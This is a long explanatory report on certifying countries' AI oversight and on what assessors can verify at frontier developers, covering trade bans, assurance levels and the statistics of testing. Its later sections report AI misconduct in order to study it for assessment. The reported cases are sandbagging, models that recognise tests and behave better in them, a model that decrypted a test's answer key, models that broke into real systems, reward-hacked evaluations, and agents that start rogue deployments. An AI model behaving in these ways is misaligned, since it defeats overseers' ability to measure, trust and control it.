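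The FAA's restrictions also protect people in the United States by keeping badly supervised airlines out, even if those airlines' governments change nothing. An AI import ban would do less on its own, because refusing cars designed with an uncertified model does not stop somebody abroad from using the same model to make a weapon. Unless the model's own country responds to the pressure, the importing country loses trade for very little added safety.

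### Banks and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does similar work on money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, founded it in 1989, so it began with some of the world's most important financial markets. FATF assessors check a country's laws against 40 recommendations and separately judge whether its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as getting banks to report suspicious transactions.

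The FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list. The country agrees to a plan for fixing the problems and stays on the list until it has done so. Foreign banks often ask customers from a listed country more questions, charge them more or drop them, even though the FATF doesn't tell other countries to stop dealing with it. The FATF also keeps a black list of countries against which it calls for stronger measures.

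*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was gray-listed. For an economy of $100 billion, that is $7.6 billion in foreign investment and lending. The country's income would fall by less, because much of that money would have had to be repaid or would have earned profits for foreigners. Investors may also have been reacting partly to the problems that got the country listed, but even half the estimated effect would be large enough to concern a finance minister.

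Governments do seem to respond. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76 percent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. These figures mostly measure whether countries have the right laws and institutions. They note that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering itself has declined, because successful laundering goes unreported. A certificate for AI oversight would have the same problem.

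A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others concluded that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were more likely to succeed. This finding is a good argument for including a trade sanction, although governments may choose to attach sanctions to the agreements they already take most seriously.

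### What the United Nations experts offer

In 2025 a panel of nine experts proposed a different kind of certificate to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), a group of former Assembly presidents. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research organization, chaired the panel, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. UNCPGA's *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, the panel's report, concerns AI that can match or exceed human intelligence across many cognitive tasks.

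The panel wants the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures: an observatory to track progress, a certification system, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency. In slides for *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn says the certificate would cover the security, development and use of "secure and trustworthy AGI". It would apply to AI systems and how people develop them, whereas the IAIO would certify governments. Glenn also calls for verification that AGI shares human values and does not deceive people, which is much harder to meet than a requirement to have a working regulator.

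The report offers countries very little in return for certification. The panel lists "incentives for compliance" among the things the UN should create, but does not propose a payment, a trade advantage or a penalty. It also promises worldwide access to the benefits of AGI, but it wants them distributed fairly to everyone, so a government would not lose its share by refusing certification. Access would be a strong incentive if only certified countries received it.

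The proposed convention could supply the missing incentive. The panel suggests that the convention might include joint research facilities for riskier forms of AGI. Members could restrict those facilities to countries that comply, though the panel does not propose this. One panel member, José Jaime Villalobos, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal for the IAIO, but the UN report does not include that proposal's trade bans.

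A year later, the panel was still looking for governments to request the special session. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn (2026) passes on a message from Bengio, who by then also co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI. It said that the UN panel had no working group on AGI and that most of its members worried more about current harms, inequality and concentrated power.

### The September call

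In September 2026 a group of national leaders asked for some of the same things. The Finnish president's office published their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on September 21 with signatures from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

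The leaders want mandatory testing before companies deploy frontier models, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring countries together when AI crosses a capability threshold. The statement includes no certificate and no penalty for a country that ignores it, so the leaders gave up almost nothing by signing it.

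Still, the signatories could found a body like the IAIO. If the Commission president's signature eventually brought in the whole EU, the countries on the September 21 list would account for about a quarter of the world's economic output. In the example above, a country gains by joining once members buy about 36 percent of its AI-related exports. If members' share of those purchases matched their share of world output, the group would fall short, but adding Britain, India, Japan and South Korea would raise its share to about 37 percent.

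Company leaders have also called for international arrangements. At a UN Security Council meeting two days after the call, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). In November the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledged that no state, company or international organization could manage all the risks alone.

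### Whether the United States and China need a certificate

The United States and China did not sign the September call, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) points out. They have the most to lose from outside supervision, because most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the least need for outside approval, because both have huge markets at home. In aviation, the United States market gives the standards much of their force. An IAIO without the United States would instead have to put pressure on it.

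The members could hurt themselves more than their targets. In the ten-market example, suppose the United States and China are two of the markets and supply AI worth $3.6 billion a year to each of the others. If all the others joined, each member would lose $4.6 billion a year, including $1 billion for compliance. That is still less than the $8 billion in exports it would lose by leaving. But refusing the American and Chinese models becomes harder as they improve. If they were worth $8 billion a year, each member would lose $9 billion by staying and would do better to leave.

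Trager and colleagues reply that leading countries have their own reasons to take part. They want safe AI and access to foreign customers, and their companies would rather meet one set of rules than dozens. These companies also have a stake in how others behave, because an accident anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry, as Chernobyl and Fukushima turned it against nuclear power. The most powerful states also share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities away from smaller groups that could threaten them. To make membership more attractive, Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

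The United States has changed its rules to gain another jurisdiction's approval. EU law allows companies to send personal data freely to a foreign country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the Commission's approval of an arrangement with the United States, partly because of American surveillance. President Biden issued an order in 2022 that limited the surveillance and let Europeans have complaints about it reviewed, and the Commission approved a new arrangement in 2023.

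This precedent shows that even the United States may seek a certificate if enough business depends on it. But the American concession was fairly modest. The president made it by order, and Congress did not have to pass a European-style privacy law. Letting an international body judge how America regulates its most strategically important industry would be a much larger concession. Either country could also move a frontier project into its defense ministry, which would put the project outside the IAIO's scope.

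### Whether the trade bans would be legal

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from discriminating between each other's products, as a ban on imports from uncertified countries would. But they exempt measures necessary to protect human life or health, and measures a country considers necessary for its essential security. They also encourage governments to base technical requirements on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

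According to Trager and colleagues, a ban would probably have to pass a four-part necessity test. A WTO panel would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how severely the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect that protecting the public from AI would easily count as important, and that a ban would probably pass the whole test if it effectively reduced the risk. They acknowledge that the ban's design would matter and that lawyers disagree about how trade law applies to AI.

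The question of alternatives may be harder than they suggest. A careful developer in an uncertified country could offer its model for inspection and argue that testing the model would protect importers just as well. The WTO considered a similar complaint about an American law that banned shrimp from countries the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the law, partly because the United States excluded shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country.

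The ruling still allowed some certification of countries. The United States revised its rules to accept other countries' methods if they were comparably effective, and tried seriously to negotiate a turtle agreement. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised scheme. An AI ban would have better prospects if it followed this example by offering every country a fair chance to join, accepting different kinds of regulation, and perhaps letting individual developers prove that their models are safe. Exempting individual developers would weaken the pressure on governments, however, because a country's best developers could keep exporting without any change in its laws.

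Retaliation may worry governments more than a lawsuit. The WTO has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when its Appellate Body was left with too few members, so a country that loses a case can often block the result by appealing. A large country whose AI exports were banned could impose tariffs on cars or wine from the countries that imposed the ban, without waiting for a ruling.

### The cost to poorer countries

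Fixed costs are a problem for small countries as well as small companies. If a country earned $30 million a year from AI-related exports to IAIO members, and a regulator cost $50 million, the country would be better off without a certificate. Its developers would lose those markets even if they had done nothing unsafe.

Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies directly for governments that ask it to. These governments would still have to punish violations, but they would not need their own teams of specialists. At $10 million a year, the country in the example would gain $20 million by joining. The leaders who signed the September call also want countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, though they do not say who should pay for it.

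After ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016 and found a significant safety concern, other countries helped it resolve the problem. Specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train its staff, and France, Britain and Singapore provided free courses. Governments had a good reason to help, since their own citizens fly on other countries' planes. They would have a similar reason to help a country whose AI models their citizens can download.

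A country that develops no AI would lose little from the import ban, because its exporters could use models from certified countries. A ban on selling chips to it would do more harm, since it might never develop an AI industry of its own. Joining could also be expensive. If China stayed outside the IAIO, a newly certified country would have to block Chinese models that its companies can now download for free, and the American or European replacements might cost more than running the regulator.

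## What evidence an assessor can check at a developer

A private assessor or national inspector has to check whether a developer's claims are true. How much they can find out depends mostly on what the developer lets them see.

Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer that once kept a model on a badly protected server, applies for a certificate. Tarn claims that its safety officer approved the release of its new model, that the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and that Tarn hasn't secretly trained a more capable one. No single kind of evidence can verify all three claims.

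### Documents and records

Anyone can check whether Tarn's system card reports every test that its safety framework promises, but not whether Tarn ran those tests as described. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

Even a long public report can omit important evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the evaluation group METR, examined Anthropic's August 2026 account of the risk that its models might pursue goals nobody intended. They read the company's internal version, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

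Internal records include meeting minutes, release checklists, incident reports and logs of who opened which files. They are the best evidence for Tarn's claim about its safety officer, because an assessor can look up who approved the release, when, and which test results existed by then. Records also show how often staff follow a rule. If an assessor draws 300 log entries at random from 100,000 and finds no violation, it can be 95 percent confident that violations make up less than about 1 percent of the log. But if the only violation in the log is the theft of a model, the assessor has a 0.3 percent chance of drawing it.

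Reviewers who see internal material sometimes disagree with the company. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR saw additional non-public material and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Records can also be incomplete by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases of models breaking into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three cases and disclosed them in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case there. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar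 severity. Anthropic might have overlooked the gap if it hadn't been preparing the files for an outsider.

An assessor can estimate how many incidents a developer has missed by searching for incidents independently and comparing the results with the developer's log. Suppose a developer called Tarn has logged 15 incidents, and the assessor finds 20, of which 12 are in Tarn's log. Tarn therefore logged 60 percent of the incidents the assessor found. If it logged 60 percent of all incidents, there were 25 in total, including two that neither found. The true total is probably higher, because incidents that are hard for Tarn to spot are likely to be hard for the assessor to spot too.

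### Interviews and desks inside the company

Interviews can show how people make decisions in practice. An assessor could ask Tarn's safety officer how the last release happened, then ask an engineer the same question separately. If the engineer says the launch date was fixed before safety testing began, the officer's signature is weaker evidence that the tests influenced the release. Brundage and colleagues consider such gaps between formal procedure and practice useful evidence, because a company that cuts corners in its decisions may also have done so in its technical safeguards.

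Employees may mislead an assessor out of loyalty or fear of losing their jobs, or they may be wrong. Even if an engineer sincerely believes that the model can't carry out a cyberattack, that is an opinion, and the assessor still has to test the model.

Some assessors now work inside a developer's offices. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, though Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. People who spend months in an office can notice things nobody would think to mention to a visitor, but like most employees, they won't see everything.

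### Testing the model

An assessor with an ordinary customer account can test the product that customers get. If the model completes a cyberattack in a test, the assessor knows it is capable of one. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the ability, refused, or recognized the test and held back, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the tester may have been unskilled. Tests through the public interface also reveal little about what someone who stole the model could do with it after removing the filters.

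High scores can also mislead if the developer has seen the test questions. Until recently, either the assessor had to risk sending its questions to the developer, or the developer had to risk handing over its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a method that avoids both risks, which Google DeepMind tried with a Gemini Flash Lite model. The model is tested inside a sealed computing environment, where the assessor can't see the weights and Google can't see the questions. Both sides can use cryptographic checks to confirm that the environment works as promised. The method makes it much harder to train a model on the questions, but a badly designed test will still be uninformative.

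An assessor needs a version of the model without safeguards to find out what it can do when they are absent. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers in cybersecurity and biology received versions with and without safeguards. Several organizations could also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

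Testing the model with and without safeguards helps an assessor distinguish what the model can't do from what the safeguards stop it from doing. Suppose Tarn's model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks without safeguards and one with them. Tarn's claim that the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack is probably false, but the results give some support to a different claim, that customers can't easily get it to do so. If the model completes two tasks without safeguards and one with them, Tarn depends much less on its safeguards.

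These tests are themselves dangerous. The four incidents at Anthropic happened because a misconfigured test connected models to the internet while they were running without their usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI described further incidents in August 2026, including one in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had switched off the filters and deliberately allowed internet access to make the conditions realistic. An assessor that wants access to a model without its safeguards therefore needs good security of its own.

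Some tests are too demanding for most assessors to run. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it did further training on them itself to find out how dangerous a criminal could make them in the same way. It then spent several weeks showing outside reviewers its methods and results, and changed parts of the process on their advice. The reviewers could judge the experiment's design, but they did not repeat the experiment.

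### Weights, training data and computing records

An assessor with access to the weights can study what happens inside the model as it answers, or train it further to see whether a hidden ability appears. The assessor can also compute a statistical signature of the model and use it to check that customers are getting the same model. Nobody can determine how a model will behave in every situation by reading its weights.

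Training data can support a narrow claim, such as "We removed papers on making viruses more contagious." The assessor can search the data for those papers, but has to trust that the developer handed over all of it. Even if the papers are absent, the model may have learned much of the same material from textbooks.

Computing records are the main evidence for Tarn's claim that it hasn't secretly trained a more capable model. A training run uses many chips for a long time, so an assessor can compare the hours Tarn's chips could have run with the hours its known projects used.

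Suppose Tarn has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. If Tarn's records account for 92 percent of the total, the missing 17 million chip-hours could support a hidden run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the European threshold for systemic risk. Tarn would have to account for about 97 percent of its chip-hours to rule out a hidden run above that threshold.

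Idle chips or sloppy bookkeeping could explain the gap. Even perfect records of Tarn's own chips wouldn't show a run on chips it rented elsewhere under another name. An assessor also can't tell from the records whether any of the models is safe.

### Four levels of assurance

Two assessors can both report finding no problem, even if one spent three weeks using a customer account and the other spent a year on site at the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear.

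| Level | Duration | Main access | What the assessor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, and some internal information about it | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, decision records, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
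| AAL-3, high | Several years | The weights of all models, training data, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of chips and unannounced visits | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

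The two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness. An AAL-1 assessor might notice that Tarn's documents contradict its policies, and an AAL-2 assessor might repeat Tarn's tests and discover that it published only the flattering results. But neither is likely to uncover well-organized fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where the assessor must assume that the company is trying hard to cheat, as rival governments might assume of each other.

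In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. One of the first examples they gave was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026.

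Practice has since moved in that direction. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the paper's criteria, this work looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1.

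Yet 16 days earlier, Jurkovic and colleagues had published a review of another section of the same report. They called that review "relatively lightweight" because they had seen only Anthropic's own text. Anthropic could truthfully describe both sections as reviewed by METR, but that description wouldn't show how much evidence the reviewers had seen. A certificate that didn't state its assurance level would leave customers with the same problem.

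Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible currently. AAL-3 requires constant automated monitoring of a company's models and computing, along with logs that prove cryptographically which training run produced which model. Researchers are still developing these tools. Companies would also have to open all their models to several outside firms for years, and somebody other than the company would have to pay. AAL-4 adds chips that can prove what they have computed, and laboratories that take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

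For the largest developers, the fees are not the obstacle. Several million dollars is roughly what OpenAI takes in every hour.

### The whole company and its unreleased models

Brundage and colleagues want assessors to examine the whole developer because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. An assessor might examine a developer's flagship product while the developer's own engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The developer might loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might fulfil it when other software divides the request into steps that look harmless.

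Models that a company uses only internally are the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's models as of July 15, when its most capable model, Model 2, was unreleased. An assessor who tested every model Anthropic sold that day would not have tested Model 2.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and explained how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them very hard to stop. This conclusion depended on how well each company was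 monitoring its agents, so METR could not have reached it by testing the models alone.

Outside testers have usually examined the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if companies accept its argument, but the timing of the attack supports its case.

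The main difficulty with assessing a whole company is the amount of work. A frontier developer may have hundreds of model versions, and an assessor can't test them all. As a workable compromise, the assessor could demand a complete list of versions, check it against the computing records, and test the models that are most capable or have the widest permissions.

### One model, several results

An assessor can get very different results from the same model depending on the tools and budget it has. Suppose a standard requires a model to succeed in fewer than 20 percent of attempts to break into a simulated company network. Used as a chatbot, Tarn's model can't run commands and never succeeds. With a command line, it succeeds in 10 percent of attempts. Adding software that keeps notes for it during long tasks raises this to 25 percent, and a budget ten times larger raises it to 40 percent. The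 model's weights are the same in all four set-ups, but it passes in the first two and fails in the last two.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the software around a model its harness, which includes the tools, memory, instructions and rules for retrying after a mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so the model didn't lose track of it. The playbook also cites tests in which the AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

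Scores can also be too high. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a person. The first result for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting flaws in them, and without those successes the figure fell to about 6 hours.

An attack's success rate means little without the cost of each attempt. If each attempt costs $50 and 2 percent succeed, an attacker who keeps trying will pay an average of $2,500 per success. A criminal who expects a $1 million ransom would gladly pay that, even though a reported 2 percent success rate might reassure a customer.

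The right test set-up depends on the claim. OpenAI advises testers to use the strongest realistic harness when they want to find out what a model can do. When comparing two models, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget, and when testing safeguards, they should attack as hard as the expected adversary would. For example, testers from the AI Security Institute used OpenAI's own coding agent to build a harness that applied one successful trick repeatedly. An unrealistically large budget could exaggerate the danger, so a standard has to specify the attacker, as it does for the theft of weights.

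A certificate should name the model, tools, safeguards and budget used in the test. If a customer connects the model to new tools, the certified result may no longer apply.

### An art installation that certified itself

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports a complete, detailed assessment of a much smaller system, the software behind the interactive film RIOT. A camera films the viewer's face, the software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the story changes accordingly.

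They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organization. It is a long questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers assessed only reliability and fairness because they ran out of time, though other areas carried a similar level of risk.

A reconstruction of the original software classified about 54 percent of faces correctly. Random guessing among four emotions would get 25 percent, so the software looked mediocre but usable. Further tests showed that it assigned a probability of only about 27 percent to its chosen answer, even when it was right. Its average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.39. The software was therefore rating all four emotions as almost equally likely, which nobody could have learned from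 the documented accuracy.

The researchers then built a larger model and trained it on more varied images. Accuracy rose to 68 percent, above the 60 percent they required, and confidence rose to 79 percent. Part of the improvement may come from the change in images, since they tested the two models on different sets. If the new confidence figure covers the same images as the accuracy figure, the software's confidence has gone from too low to too high for its accuracy.

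To check fairness, the developers measured accuracy by gender, race and age. The largest gap between racial groups was just under 8 percentage points, which they judged acceptable. Accuracy for people over 70 was only 46 percent. They accepted this because they could not find more training images of old people, who were not the installation's main audience. An independent assessor might have made the same decision, but here the developers were judging their own system.

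Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness, but said this did not make it legal under the EU's AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity, and completing it does not replace the Act's assessment procedure. A provider also needs a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Because the Act treats emotion recognition as biometrics, the provider will also need a notified body unless the missing standards or substitute specifications are available in time.

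The exercise was still useful because the questionnaire helped the researchers find problems, which they then fixed. But they could retrain their model as often as they liked, and it had only about 300,000 adjustable numbers. An assessor at a frontier developer has to judge a model that somebody else built and that is perhaps a million times larger.

### Requirements that an assessor can verify well today

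An assessor could now confirm with reasonable confidence Tarn's claim that the safety officer approved the release. The assessor could disprove the claim about cyberattacks but not fully prove it, and would need something like AAL-3 access to rule out a secret model.

Assessors can best verify requirements about what a developer has done or about controls they can test. The methods in the table all exist already, but many depend on access that developers don't yet routinely give.

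| Requirement | How an assessor can check it | What the assessor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved staff can reach the model weights | Compare access lists with staff records, then try to get in with an ordinary employee's login | Copies missing from the developer's inventory, or approved staff who take bribes |
| Machines holding the weights can send out only a little data without approval | Try to exceed the limit | Someone who carries out a storage drive |
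| The developer reports serious incidents | Search the logs separately and compare the results with the reports | Incidents that left no trace in the logs |
| The developer follows its own safety framework | Match each promise to dated records and interview staff separately | Very little if the promises are specific, but a vague promise can fit almost any conduct |
| The developer ran the tests it describes | Repeat a sample with the same model, tools and budget | Unfavorable tests that nobody recorded |
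| Customers get the model that the assessor tested | Compare the model's statistical signature with answers from the public service | Changes after the check, or in the surrounding software |
| Monitoring covers the agents that staff use internally | Compare the list of running agents with the monitoring records | Agents missing from the list |
| Staff can shut down every agent quickly | Order a shutdown without warning and time it | Failures that happen only in a real emergency |

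## What assessment cannot establish about a model's safety

An assessor can confirm from the record that Tarn's safety officer approved a release. Confirming that the released model will never help a customer make a nerve agent is much harder, because that would be a rare future event and the model may respond differently to an assessor than to a customer.

### Three million clean trials

After *n* independent trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95 percent confident that a model's failure rate is below about 3/*n*, the same limit that applies to *n* years without a catastrophe. If the model fails in a share *p* of its uses, the chance that all *n* trials are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. That chance is about 5 percent when *np* is 3.

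To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, an assessor needs three million trials without a failure. That is still a weak guarantee for a popular product, because a model used a billion times a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day at that rate. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the assessor would need three billion trials without a failure.

Running a model three million times costs little compared with training it, but somebody has to judge the answers. Judging them at a minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work, so the assessor would probably use another AI model as the judge. If that judge misses 30 percent of failures, the assessor needs about 4.3 million trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the developer then fixes the fault, the earlier trials were run on a model that is no longer on sale, and strictly the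 assessor has to start counting again.

The trials also have to be independent. If an assessor writes 3,000 questions and has a program rephrase each one 1,000 times, the model will probably respond in the same way to most versions of a question. In the worst case, the three million trials provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones, and the bound is one in 1,000.

The bound holds only for uses that resemble the trials. If one use in 100,000 is a kind of long session that the assessor never tried, and the model fails in a tenth of those, then a billion uses a day would produce 1,000 failures a day. The assessor would see none of them, however many trials it ran, unless it tried that kind of session. Criminals make the problem worse because they choose their inputs. Somebody who finds a phrase that gets around the safeguards can use it every time, however rare it is in ordinary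 conversation.

A count of failures also doesn't measure how severe they are. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, by Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, estimates the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions at Apollo Research. The costliest 1 percent of sessions accounted for 20 percent of the total cost. Two statistical curves fitted the data best. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest one would typically cost about $10,000 according to one curve and about $760,000 according to the other. An assessor who has only the 25,400 sessions can't tell which forecast to believe.

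### When no test finds an ability

No number of failed attempts proves that a model can't carry out a cyberattack. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, an assessor who ran only three attempts would have had a 34 percent chance of seeing all three fail.

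The institute later tested a newer version of the same model. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer version completed the attack twice as often and broke into a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

OpenAI's approach to this uncertainty is reasonable. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability. At that level a model can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI stepped up the testing of its safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level. A standard could likewise treat a dangerous ability as present until the developer gives good evidence that it is absent.

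The usual evidence that a model is safe is that it fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous ones, which leaves a margin of safety. For example, a model that can't find a known flaw in a small program is unlikely to break into a bank's systems. This argument weakens as models get better at the easy tasks. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that the models score close to the maximum. Saturated tests can't show how far a model's abilities exceed what they measure.

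A model might also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the hidden skill without the password. An assessor with access to the weights could try the same method on a real model. But somebody would have to supply the good examples, and nobody should write them for a task like building a new pathogen.

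### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test can behave better during it than in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell the difference, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. The human comparison group would do so 92 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Current models are much more capable, so the 2025 figure is probably too low for them.

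There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which describes training OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its users' wishes. After the training, the share of tests in which the model acted covertly fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But its reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved less in those cases. The improvement may therefore be smaller outside tests.

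Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. The true rate could be higher, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

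By early 2026, evaluation awareness was preventing some assessors from reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research saw so much of it in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that the group did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the same model's sabotage risk, and its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness may have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. In March, Anthropic described two cases in which Opus 4.6, while searching the web for the answer to a hard question, suspected that the question came from a test. In both cases, the model identified the test, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

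If a model behaves well in every test it recognizes, only the tests it doesn't recognize count as evidence. If it recognizes 99 percent of tests, three million clean trials count as only 30,000, and the 3/*n* bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

Assessors can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. They would still need to know whether the model took the test for real use, and the model's own statements are poor evidence of that. Models can also mistake real systems for tests. In the four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that has learned to expect tests might be careless with real systems because it thinks they are fake.

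### Whether Anthropic could have had a certificate

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report is a real case for considering what an assessor could certify. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals nobody intended) as low for its models as of July 15, up from very low in its previous report.

Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. Others concern safeguards, such as the monitoring of agents inside the company. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

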